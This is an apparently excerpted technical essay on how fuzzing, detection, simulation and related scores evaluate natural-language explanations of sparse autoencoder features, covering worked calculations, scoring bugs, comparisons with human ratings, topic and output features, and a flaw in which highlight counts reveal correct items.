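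Each failed call can lose five verdicts. With only five wrongly highlighted items in a run, one failure can remove most or all of them, and balanced accuracy is undefined if none are left. For this reason, Chen's comparisons for Gemma 3 covered only 386 of the 500 GPT-2 features. The average over the remaining features may be biased if some explanations or texts are more likely than others to cause malformed replies.

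Scoring can also fail when a test has fewer items than the batch size. In *Minor Scorer Bugs*, a report filed while integrating EleutherAI's library into Neuronpedia, hijohnnylin (2024) wrote that the code then set every prediction to -1 and returned an empty table without an error message. A maintainer answered that the code used the batch size to check the length of the scorer's reply. hijohnnylin also asked whether the code would process a leftover batch, such as the last 3 of 13 items. Leftover batches are rare with the usual totals of 25, 70 and 200, which all divide by five.

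The same report described a crash when none of the items had an active token. The code uses the activating items to decide how many tokens to highlight in the wrong ones, so with no activating items it divided by zero. The maintainer said the library used to stop at such errors, but the developers had changed it for large runs so that it logs them and continues with default outputs. A few missing or meaningless results would then be easy to overlook in a run over many thousands of features.

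The score can be wrong even when the scorer's verdicts are valid. Chen recomputed the balanced accuracy of 1,001 stored runs from the scorer's individual answers, and 112 of them did not match the score displayed on Neuronpedia. The displayed scores averaged 0.845 and the recomputed ones 0.838. Each stored item also has a field that records whether the scorer was right, and for 172 of 25,011 items this field was inconsistent with the scorer's answer.

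## What the highlights add to a test of the whole context

Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores. The gap is clearest when the explanation names only a common word. Detection is then difficult because many random texts contain the word, but fuzzing is easy because a random highlight seldom lands on it.

### A common word in rare surroundings

Suppose that a feature is active on a common word, but only in a few particular surroundings, and that the explanation names the word and leaves out the surroundings. The word makes up 2% of all tokens, which is roughly how common "and" is in English. If it occurs evenly throughout the text, the chance that a random 32-token context contains it at least once is

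$$1-(1-0.02)^{32}\approx 0.48$$

An ideal detection scorer, one that applies the explanation without mistakes, accepts every activating context because they all contain the word. But it also accepts the 48% of non-activating contexts that contain the word in other surroundings, so its balanced accuracy is only (1 + 0.52)/2 = 0.76.

In fuzzing, the same scorer accepts every correct highlight. If each wrong item has one highlighted token, that token has a 2% chance of being the word, so the scorer rejects 98% of the wrong items and gets a score of 0.99. With more highlighted tokens per item, the score is closer to 1, because the scorer should accept an item only if every highlighted token fits. This holds for both active and default fuzzing.

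The calculation works only because the surroundings are rare. If the feature were active on every occurrence of the word, no non-activating context could contain it, and detection would also reach 1. What matters is the share $u$ of tokens that are the word but do not activate the feature. With contexts of $L$ tokens and one highlighted token per wrong item, the ideal scores are approximately

$$\text{BA}_{\text{detection}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+(1-u)^{L}\big),\qquad \text{BA}_{\text{fuzzing}}=1-\tfrac{u}{2}$$

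For 32-token contexts, this gives:

| Inactive occurrences of the word, as a share of tokens | Random contexts that contain the word | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.984 | above 0.999 |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 0.862 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 50 | 48% | 0.762 | 0.990 |
| 1 in 20 | 81% | 0.597 | 0.975 |

Longer contexts make detection harder still. At 127 tokens, the length used in Neuronpedia's newer Gemma runs, a word that makes up 2% of tokens appears in 92% of contexts, and the ideal detection score drops to 0.54. The fuzzing score does not change, because it depends on the highlighted tokens, not the length of the context.

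The two scores are useful together. A detection score of 0.76 on its own could mean that the explanation names the wrong word, or that it names the right word and leaves something out. A fuzzing score of 0.99 rules out the first possibility. But from the fuzzing score alone, the explanation would look nearly perfect, even though it is missing the condition that decides whether the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which explanations that identify the tokens but not the contexts can score high in fuzzing and lower in detection, especially if the tokens are common.

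### When the explanation is too broad

Detection reveals that an explanation leaves out the necessary context only if the word is common. The feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" is an example with a rarer word. The example comes from Bills and colleagues' work on simulation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues found a feature active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and that an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score.

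Suppose again that "stop" makes up one in 10,000 tokens, and that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't". On ordinary text, a reader using the explanation "the word stop" would wrongly expect the feature to activate on nine in ten occurrences of the word. Yet an ideal scorer using this explanation would get more than 0.99 in both fuzzing and detection, because very few of the wrong items would involve a "stop".

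An explanation that is too narrow loses much more. If half of the feature's activity follows "won't", a scorer that reads "stop after don't" will reject half of the correct items and score 0.75 in either test. More generally, when the wrong items almost never match the explanation, both scores are close to

$$\text{BA}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}(1+R)$$

where $R$ is recall, the share of the feature's activity that the explanation covers. Precision has almost no effect. Someone who chose between explanations by their fuzzing scores would therefore tend to pick the ones that left qualifications out, since a wrong qualification lowers the score and a missing one usually does not.

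A fuzzing scorer could check the text around the highlighted tokens, but the items seldom require it to. Fuzzing therefore tests which token activates the feature, but barely tests what context the activation depends on.

Gao and colleagues expected this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. Because measuring precision with GPT-4 simulations was too expensive, they used Neuron to Graph, which automatically generates explanations in the form of short token patterns with wildcards. The software takes a text that activates the feature and looks for the shortest ending that still activates it. For the "stop" feature, this would be "don't stop", since "stop" alone is not enough. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding, one position at a time, to find which ones matter. Matching these patterns against new text takes little compute, so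 both precision and recall can be measured. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. But they cannot express a general idea like "common idioms", so the method can't replace explanations in English.

EleutherAI also tried to test precision by having a language model read the explanation and write ten texts that should activate the feature. Given "the word stop", the model might write about a bus stop, and the feature would stay inactive. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, the generated texts failed to activate the feature. Some of these explanations may have left out necessary context, although the model may also have written bad examples. The method can also miss an explanation that is too broad, if the model happens to write only "don't stop".

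### Features that need no particular surroundings

Some features depend on the token alone, and for them an explanation like "the word stop" would be complete. EleutherAI looked for such features in GPT-2 by first selecting those with at most twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each activating token among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature was still active. In the earlier layers, a substantial portion of the 1,000 sampled features were independent of context by this test. The same test would show that the explanation in the "stop" example is missing a condition, since random tokens would almost never include "don't" or "won't" in the right place.

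An SAE with many of these simple features can still have a high average fuzzing score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia language models and on copies with randomised weights, then scored 100 features per SAE. (In the earlier experiments, the SAE that scored 0.55 was itself randomly initialised, while the language model was trained.) In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and detection results were similar. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower.

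To see what kind of features these were, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

An entropy of zero means that the feature is active on only one token. In the randomised models, entropy tended to be low, which suggests that most features responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, where more abstract features would be expected. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference. The individual scores can still be right, since an explanation that names the token can be correct for a token feature. But a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found anything more complex than words.

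### Agreement with other tests

The scores of many explanations show whether the difference between testing tokens and testing contexts matters in practice. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features from four layers, using several tests. Two of them, like detection, work on whole contexts without highlights. Embedding scoring converts the explanation and each context into lists of numbers and compares them for similarity of meaning. Surprisal scoring measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the text. These are the Spearman correlations, which compare how two tests rank the explanations:

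| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Fuzzing and detection scores have a correlation of 0.73. Fuzzing is much closer to simulation, which also tests individual tokens, while detection is closer to the two other tests of whole contexts. So the highlights change what the test measures, even though most explanations that do well with highlights also do well without them.

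The correlations also allow a rough check on whether detection has anything in common with simulation beyond what it shares with fuzzing. With $F$, $D$ and $S$ for fuzzing, detection and simulation, the partial correlation of detection and simulation at a fixed fuzzing score is

$$r_{DS\cdot F}=\frac{0.44-0.73\times0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.73^2)(1-0.75^2)}}\approx-0.24$$

Among explanations with the same fuzzing score, those with higher detection scores thus tend to do slightly worse in simulation. Adding detection to fuzzing would do little to make it a better low-compute substitute for simulation, but the two are worth combining because detection measures something else.

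Simulation is not a perfect reference, since explanations like "the word stop" pass it too. In earlier experiments, EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of fuzzing and detection, and treated this as a sanity check, not as proof that the scores were right. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator on a smaller set of 100 features, simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement between simulation and these two tests therefore comes from the simulator's errors.

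### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to judge how well explanations fitted particular contexts. The raters had four options, from "Explanation not related to the text" to "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens". They rated 81 explanations on 700 contexts, with at least five contexts for each feature. The average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. They correlated much less strongly with embedding and surprisal scores, at 0.32 and 0.34.

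Fuzzing's lead over detection is modest for a sample of this size. The 95% interval around 0.69 runs from about 0.55 to 0.79, which includes the figure for detection. The rating scale also favours fuzzing, because the top option is specifically about tokens. Raters had no option for marking down an explanation that fits too many other texts, so a rater who saw "don't stop" with the explanation "the word stop" could reasonably choose the top rating.

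In a second comparison with people, the human participants see no explanation of the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used a task called intruder detection. The participant sees five 32-token contexts and has to pick out the intruder, which activates other features but not the one being tested. The other four contexts all activate that feature at a similar strength. Highlights mark the active tokens in those four contexts and random tokens in the intruder. The feature's score is the share of correct choices, which would be 20% by guessing.

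For example, four of the texts might have the names of football positions highlighted, while the fifth has "in" and "of" highlighted in a sentence about *The Lord of the Rings*. A person can find the odd one out without putting the pattern into words. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 56 features of a small language model, SmolLM2, and were right 65% of the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same task had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs.

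These are the Pearson correlations between intruder detection and the F1 scores of the two tests that use explanations:

| Intruder detection by | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Language model | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The gap between fuzzing and detection is clearer here than in the human ratings. If the two tests agreed equally well with people, a gap as large as the one between 0.69 and 0.50 would occur by chance in about one in sixty samples of this size. For the 81 rated explanations, the corresponding chance is about one in ten. Both figures are approximate, but they account for fuzzing and detection having scored the same features.

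The result suggests that when people can recognise a feature's pattern, its explanation tends to do well in fuzzing. However, fuzzing and intruder detection both highlight active tokens in some texts and random tokens in others, so a participant can succeed in both by noticing that the random highlights make no sense. Detection may correlate less with intruder detection simply because it has no highlights. Intruder detection also cannot show that a particular explanation is correct, because the participants never see one. Another reason for caution about all of these correlations is that van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing less reliable than detection when they varied the corpus, the explainer or the wording.

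### When scorers accept the wrong highlights

The highlights can add something only if the scorer rejects the wrong ones. EleutherAI's scorer, Llama 3 70B, largely failed to do this in the July 2024 experiments with active fuzzing. On activating texts with correct highlights, its verdicts in fuzzing and detection mostly agreed.

If a scorer accepts every wrong highlight, its balanced accuracy is half the share of correct highlights it accepts, so it cannot exceed 0.5. The score would still differ between explanations, but only because the scorer recognised some activating texts more often than others. Detection already measures that, so the highlights would add nothing.

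EleutherAI also found no correlation between fuzzing and detection scores for explanations written from random samples of activating contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.73 that Paulo and colleagues reported later. The earlier experiments were mainly on GPT-2 and the later ones on Gemma 2, with a newer version of Llama as the scorer. The test items may also have changed. If the later experiment placed its wrong highlights in non-activating contexts, as its item counts suggest, a scorer could reject many of them because the text was unrelated to the explanation. It could reject the same texts in detection for the same reason, which would make the two scores correlate.

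The later correlations are therefore not evidence that scorers have learned to reject wrong highlights inside activating texts. To find out whether they have, researchers would need to run active fuzzing with a current scorer and report separately how often it rejects the wrong highlights. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether a middling active fuzzing score comes from a poor explanation or from a scorer that can't do the task.

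### Explanations on which the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues describe several features for which two tests gave very different scores. One, from an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, resembles the common-word example. Its explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further details about it, "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The explanation scored 0.9 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection.

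The feature was mostly active on "is" in sentences such as "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". With "is" highlighted, the scorer correctly accepted the item. Without highlights, it wrongly rejected the same kind of sentence and accepted non-activating texts, including one that contained "is better in the long run". A large share of English sentences contain a linking verb, and the remark about tone was too vague to separate the activating ones from the rest.

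The detection score is lower than the common-word calculation suggests. An ideal scorer would accept every text with a linking verb, including all the activating ones, so its score could not fall below 0.5. The real scorer rejected some texts, including activating ones. Applying the explanation literally would have meant accepting nearly every text, so the scorer probably tried to guess which sentences the explanation was meant to cover, which it did not need to do when tokens were highlighted.

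The feature for web addresses, with its 0.97 in fuzzing and 0.19 in simulation, shows a different limit: the fuzzing scorer never had to choose the active tokens itself. A simple example shows how such a low correlation can arise. Suppose that the feature is active on one token in each 32-token context, and that the simulator marks all 15 tokens of the link around it equally. The correlation is then

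$$\sqrt{\frac{1\times17}{15\times31}}\approx0.19$$

even though the active token is always among those the simulator marked. The feature's real activity may look different, but the example shows that an explanation can find the right link every time and still say almost nothing about which part of it matters. Fuzzing gives full credit for this as long as the wrong highlights fall outside links.

Two other disagreements involve embedding scores, which, like detection scores, depend on the whole context. An explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 in simulation but only 0.43 with embeddings. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", but the whole sentence is about costs and does not resemble a description of conjunctions. Another feature's explanation, about words that connect clauses or indicate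 movement, scored 0.74 with embeddings but only 0.04 in simulation. Most of the activating sentences mentioned motion, but in one of them the simulator marked "waited" and a later "to" and missed the feature's real activity in "to close down".

Paulo and colleagues chose these cases for discussion, so they don't show how often the tests disagree. But a low score on one test is not enough to reject an explanation. "Plus" was a good description of where the feature was active, even though its embedding score was below chance.

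### Reading fuzzing and detection together

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that uses such disagreements to help researchers find faulty explanations and work out what went wrong. Each feature comes with explanations from three language models, and each explanation has a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. The fuzzing items are of the active kind. Kim and colleagues interpret a low fuzzing score with a high detection score as a sign that the explanation captures the general context but misses a pattern in the tokens. The tool labels this "Missed Syntax", and it uses "Missed Context" for explanations that leave out a shared topic, domain or tone.

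Three experts used the tool on 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled some by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. The scores had little influence on their decisions. One expert disregarded them, another reported that they hardly mattered, and the third used them to check a first judgement but never changed it. The experts also differed over what the explanations had missed. After automatic labelling, their totals for Missed Syntax were 70, 1,187 and 820, and for Missed Context 731, 243 and 590. If experts who can see the activating texts disagree this much about whether an explanation missed syntax or context, two scores are unlikely to be enough to distinguish these cases reliably.

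Kim and colleagues also labelled features using rules based only on the scores, and compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one team member had labelled with help from a language model. Among the features with no coherent pattern, the rules classified 58% as well explained and identified only 10% correctly. This is a reason not to use scores as the only filter, but the rules were lenient. They accepted an explanation if its average score was above 0.35, although chance level is 0.5 for each of the three scores. Kim and colleagues give no figure for how often fuzzing and detection disagreed.

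For a single feature, a small difference between the two scores means little. With 100 correct and 100 wrong items and scores around 0.76, sampling error alone can produce a gap of about 0.08, and changes in the explanation's wording can add to it. A scorer can also get a high fuzzing score from cues in the items without using the explanation, as Chen found.

When both scores are low, the cause may be the feature rather than the explainer. Some features have no clear pattern in the text that activates them but a clear effect on what the model writes next. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words associated with reputation, with a detection score of only 0.6. A correct explanation of the feature's effect could still be of little use to a scorer that has to predict where the feature is active.

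The table gives the most likely reading of each combination:

| | High detection | Low detection |
|---|---|---|
| **High fuzzing** | The explanation names the right tokens and fits the contexts. It may still be too broad if the tokens are rare, as with "stop". | The explanation names the right tokens but not the surroundings they need, and the tokens are common, as with linking verbs. |
| **Low fuzzing** | The explanation fits the topic or type of text but not the active tokens. This reading is safest with active fuzzing and a scorer known to reject wrong highlights. | The explanation is wrong, the feature has no coherent pattern, or the feature is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output. |

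## How explanations that describe the whole context fare

Some explanations, such as "text about food", name a topic or a type of text without saying which tokens activate the feature. Such an explanation can be true of every text in which the feature is active and still give a scorer no way to judge whether the right tokens are highlighted. Its fuzzing score then depends mostly on whether the wrong highlights are in activating or non-activating contexts.

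### When the verdict ignores the highlights

Suppose that a scorer with the explanation "text about food" accepts every item whose text seems to be about food, wherever the highlights are. Let $q_+$ be the share of activating contexts it accepts and $q_-$ the share of non-activating ones. In active fuzzing, the correct and wrong items both come from activating contexts, so the scorer accepts both at the rate $q_+$. In default fuzzing, the wrong items come from non-activating contexts, and it accepts those at the rate $q_-$. This gives

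$$\text{BA}_{\text{active}}=\tfrac12\big(q_+ + (1-q_+)\big)=\tfrac12,\qquad \text{BA}_{\text{default}}=\tfrac12\big(q_+ + (1-q_-)\big)=\text{BA}_{\text{detection}}$$

For example, suppose the scorer accepts 90% of activating contexts and 4% of non-activating ones. In active fuzzing with 50 correct and 20 wrong items, it accepts 45 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.10)/2 = 0.50. In default fuzzing with 100 of each, it accepts 90 correct items and rejects 96 wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.93, the same as in detection on these texts. A scorer that never misjudged the topic would get 1 in default fuzzing but 0.5 in active fuzzing.

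The value of 0.5 is an average over many draws. The correct and wrong items are different texts, so the standard error is about 0.04 for a draw of 50 correct and 20 wrong items. Plain accuracy (0.67 on these 70 items) and F1 (0.80) would obscure the failure, as they do for a scorer that always answers yes.

Chen proves a corresponding result for rules that use only the highlights, which score exactly 0.5 if correct and wrong items have the same distribution of highlights. In active fuzzing, correct and wrong items have the same distribution of texts, so a rule that uses only the text cannot beat chance. The scorer that EleutherAI used in July 2024 largely failed to reject wrong highlights and behaved much like a text-only rule, whatever the explanation.

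### When the scorer also checks the tokens

Real scorers are told to judge the highlighted tokens, but those instructions fit a topic explanation poorly. The published fuzzing prompt opens with two examples of a feature, "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment". Under the strict rule, every marked token must represent the feature. This is clear to judge for male pronouns, but it is unclear whether "the" in an angry review should count as negative sentiment.

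A scorer that applies the strict rule may accept "soup" in a text about food and reject "of". Let $c$ be the chance that a correct highlight passes this token check, and $w$ the chance that a wrong one does. If the token check is independent of the topic check, the scores become

$$\text{BA}_{\text{active}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,q_+(c-w),\qquad \text{BA}_{\text{default}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(q_+c-q_-w)$$

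With the same 90% and 4% as before, and some invented values for $c$ and $w$, the explanation "text about food" gets these scores:

| Behaviour of scorer and feature | $c$ | $w$ | Active fuzzing | Default fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer ignores the highlights | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Strict scorer, feature active on food words | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Strict scorer, feature active on all sorts of words | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
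| Strict scorer, feature active mainly on punctuation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

If the feature is active on food words, the strict rule raises the active score, because random highlights often fall on function words. It lowers the default score slightly, because the scorer had already rejected most of the wrong items by topic, and the token check mainly makes it reject some correct ones.

The case in the last row is more worrying. A feature can follow the topic of food perfectly but be active on the commas in texts about food. A strict scorer will then reject most of the correct highlights, and in active fuzzing the explanation scores below chance even though it describes the texts correctly.

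### The food feature

Paulo and colleagues published scores for a real feature of this kind, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. The explanation about food and leftovers scored 0.89 in both fuzzing and detection, while a vague grammatical explanation scored 0.57 in fuzzing and 0.54 in detection.

The food explanation's equal scores are what default fuzzing would produce if the scorer judged by topic alone. In active fuzzing, a scorer that ignored the highlights would have scored about 0.5 instead, so either the wrong highlights were in non-activating contexts or the scorer used the highlights.

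The equal scores don't show which of these is true. A scorer that recognises 92% of the food texts and, among those, passes 95% of the correct highlights but only 10% of the wrong ones would also get 0.89 in active fuzzing. The explanation gives some help in judging the highlights, because it mentions leftovers, eating, serving and amounts of food, and a scorer could look for such words there. The measured scores could also match by chance even if the underlying scores differ, since each has a standard error of about 0.02 with 100 correct and 100 wrong items.

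Explanations that aren't about a topic can also score nearly the same in fuzzing and detection. The broader explanation of the "buffer" feature, which is mostly about particular words, scored 0.95 in fuzzing and 0.93 in detection. A more direct test would be to move the highlights in the activating food texts to inactive tokens and run the scorer again. If it accepted almost as many items as before, it was judging the topic rather than the highlighted tokens.

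The grammatical explanation does describe tokens, but it fails because almost every English text contains prepositions and articles, and a random highlight often falls next to one. The explanation therefore fits correct and wrong items about equally well in both tests. Its score of 0.57 is at the upper edge of the middle half of scores for random explanations.

### Features that extend over a passage

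If the explanation "text about food" gets a low score in active fuzzing, the simplest possibility is that it doesn't identify the tokens that activate the feature. The feature might be active only on "leftovers" and a few words for portions, in which case naming those words would fix the explanation. But a feature that is active throughout a passage may have no such words to name.

Suppose a feature is active on 28 of the 32 tokens in a context about food. Active fuzzing can place its wrong highlights only on the other four tokens, which are in the same sentences as the active ones. An explanation that correctly describes the passage gives no reason to accept a highlight on one token and reject it on the next. Default fuzzing can also be a problem, because the strict rule penalises long highlights. A scorer that independently accepts 95% of active tokens would accept all 28 only 24% of the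 time.

Paulo and colleagues left the study of features active over longer contexts to future work. Since then, several groups have trained SAEs specifically to find features that follow a topic or a whole passage. Their results show that the choice of test greatly affects these features' scores.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a fifth of an SAE's features to respond similarly on neighbouring tokens. Simple classifiers could then identify the subject of exam questions more accurately from this SAE's features than from those of ordinary SAEs. The interpretability scores did not improve. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE and two ordinary ones all scored 0.83, and on a small Pythia model the new one scored 0.81 against 0.83 and 0.85. The scoring came from SAEBench, a public benchmark that shows contexts without highlights, so it did not test whether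 explanations of the topic features pick out the tokens that activate them. The scores are also averages over all features, so it is hard to tell how the topic features did on their own.

A test that predicts activity from the explanation gave a different result. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature carry some of its activity forward. At token $t$, the feature has a momentary activation $a^{(t)}$ and a running state

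$$h^{(t)}=\lambda\,h^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda)\,a^{(t)}$$

where training sets $\lambda$ separately for each feature. At $\lambda=0.9$, the effect of an activation on the state falls by half in about seven tokens. At 0.99, this takes about 69 tokens, more than twice the length of a typical fuzzing context.

Luo and colleagues compared the slowest 1% of features with the fastest half, using a pipeline modelled on the one by Bills and colleagues. On Pythia, the slow features scored 0.84 and the fast ones 0.93. On Gemma, the scores were 0.79 and 0.89. Yet the slow features carried more information about the subject of the text. A classifier using features chosen by slowness alone identified the current subject almost as efficiently as one using features chosen with the help of subject labels.

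Luo and colleagues attribute the low scores to testing persistent features on specific tokens. Two details of the experiment support this. They scored the momentary activation, but the information about the subject was in the running state. The slower features' momentary activations also fell on punctuation and conjunctions more often than expected, so a judge given a description of a broad subject would have had to predict activity on commas, much as in the last row of the table above.

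Token-by-token simulation does not always penalise topic explanations this heavily. Chen shows that a prediction that is constant within each text can reach at most a certain correlation, which depends on how much of the feature's variance lies between texts. For equal numbers of activating and non-activating 32-token contexts, with $k$ equally active tokens in each activating one, the limit works out at

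$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{k}{64-k}}$$

This is 0.13 for one active token, 0.58 for 16 and 1 for all 32. So a perfect topic explanation can score higher in simulation as the feature activates on more of the passage, while its active fuzzing score stays at 0.5 until there are no inactive tokens left to highlight.

### Features with no tokens to highlight

Some newer SAEs don't give features a value on each token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged a model's activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. Each feature has one value for the whole turn, so fuzzing is impossible because there are no specific activating tokens to highlight.

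The turn-level SAE's features can describe things that are hard to attribute to a single word. In one turn, a chatbot wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-level SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while an ordinary SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake.

Der and colleagues compared the two SAEs using two tests. In the first, a judge used the feature descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten texts, and succeeded 95.0% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 73.9% with the turn-level one. In the second, the judge chose which list of features described the turn more completely, and preferred the turn-level features to the ordinary ones 79.7% of the time. These tests evaluate lists of features, so they don't validate any single explanation. But they show that a test of telling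 texts apart favours distinctive details, even when another set of features describes the text more fully.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on averages over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens and adapted the score to match. For each feature, a judge decides whether the explanation fits each of eight complete 128-token contexts, four active and four inactive. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of active contexts accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected. A judge that accepts every context gets 0, compared with 0.5 in balanced accuracy, so these scores are not interchangeable with fuzzing scores.

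In a separate check, Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 randomly chosen features per SAE. They counted a feature as high-level if at least six of its ten strong contexts shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In one of the new SAEs, 34.8% of the features were high-level, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary one. A high-level feature isn't necessarily active throughout a passage, but the 17.2% figure suggests that explanations about meaning and topic matter for ordinary SAEs too.

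Fuzzing scores do exist for one group of very active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) identifies 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B that mostly respond to a single language. Each is active on more than 10% of the tokens in its language and in at least 98% of the example texts. In the last layer, some are active across almost an entire sentence. The median scores for the whole group were 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.75 in detection, about the same as for ordinary features.

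These scores don't show that the explanations could separate active from inactive tokens within one sentence. The test had 50 activating and 50 non-activating examples per feature. Almost every text in a feature's language activates it, so nearly all the non-activating examples must have been in other languages. If the wrong highlights were in those examples, a scorer could have rejected many of them by language or style without considering which words were marked. The published scores come from tests other than active fuzzing, so only the calculation supports the prediction of about 0.5 in active fuzzing for features that extend over a passage.

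### Features better described by what they make the model say

An explanation can also score low because it describes the tokens that activate the feature instead of the tokens the feature promotes. EleutherAI gives an example of a feature in a small Pythia model that was active on function words and punctuation, where the explainer at first found no interesting pattern. The feature most strongly promoted "her", "she" and "herself" as the model's next token, and the explainer could describe it correctly once it had this list.

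The correct description would still score poorly in fuzzing. A scorer given the explanation "promotes female pronouns" would probably reject a correct highlight on a comma, and might accept an incorrect one on "she". To judge the items properly, it would have to work out what Pythia would predict after each highlighted token.

Paulo and colleagues call these output features. One example is the "reputation" feature in Gemma, which is active where words about reputation are likely to come next. They argue that output features are easier to describe by their effect, because the explainer then only has to identify a simple pattern in the output. Describing when the feature is active can require approximating everything the model computed up to that point.

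To test such descriptions, they introduced intervention scoring. For each feature, they took 30 prompts and cut each one off at the first token that activated the feature. The model then continued each prompt with up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature boosted. A scorer measured how much more likely the explanation $z$ became after the boosted text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid\text{boosted text})-\log p(z\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

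A very strong boost could make almost any feature look easy to interpret, because the model would repeat the same words after every prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each boost until it changed the model's predictions by a fixed amount, and compared features only when that amount was the same.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, meaning they were somewhat easier to explain by their effects. This supports the idea that some features with low fuzzing scores are output features, but the relation is too weak to identify which ones. The two scores had little relation in the early layers, where intervention scores were low for all features. They also had little relation in layer 41, though the reason is unclear. The scores are also for different explanations, one written from activating contexts and the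 other from changes in the model's predictions, and a feature with a low fuzzing score could have a low intervention score too.

### Writing and scoring these explanations

An explanation should include both the tokens and their surroundings when the feature allows it. "Words for food and portions, such as 'leftovers', in texts about meals" gives a scorer something to check in both fuzzing designs and in detection. The tokens have to be right, though, because the scorer will reject correct highlights if the explanation restricts them wrongly. If the feature is active on most tokens of a passage, the explanation should include that.

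Prompting the explainer to consider tokens and surroundings separately may not be enough to improve its explanations' scores. Paulo and colleagues tried a prompt that made it list the marked words, then look for patterns in the surrounding text, then write the explanation. The median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, and the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73.

Stating whether the design is active or default matters most for topic explanations, because their scores depend heavily on it. Reporting the share of tokens on which the feature is active within its activating contexts also helps, because when that share is high, wrong highlights may hardly differ from correct ones.

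A low fuzzing score alone is not enough reason to discard a feature that activates across a passage. Detection with longer contexts is a better test of such a feature, especially when the non-activating texts cover neighbouring topics, such as farming or kitchen equipment for the explanation "text about food". If the detection score is also low, intervention scoring can show whether the feature clearly affects the model's output.

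## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

A high fuzzing score can also be misleading, because the highlights sometimes reveal which items are correct. If wrong items nearly always have more highlighted tokens than correct ones, a scorer could tell them apart by counting. In a study dated December 2026, Chen found that counting alone beat the language models that produced the fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia. There is much less evidence that those models were counting.

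### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen calls a rule explanation-free if its verdict depends only on how the software built the item, which in fuzzing means the number and positions of the highlighted tokens. Such a rule uses neither the explanation nor the words of the text, so it has no information about what the feature responds to. If it reliably scores above 0.5, the software must be highlighting correct and wrong items differently.

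Earlier checks of fuzzing were not designed to find such differences. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change with the pipeline's settings, but a cue present in every setting can raise all the scores without making them vary. Heap and colleagues changed the language model under study but kept the same method of building the items.

### Counting the highlighted tokens

The code behind Neuronpedia's scores applies its activation threshold to correct items, but not when it sets how many tokens to highlight in wrong ones.

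Suppose that in each activating context, a feature has an activation of 10 on one token and 2 on the next. Only the first token reaches the threshold, 0.3 of the context's maximum, so every correct item has one highlighted token. But both tokens are active, so every wrong item has two highlighted tokens. This is why the wrong items in the stored GPT-2 runs had nearly twice as many highlighted tokens as the correct ones.

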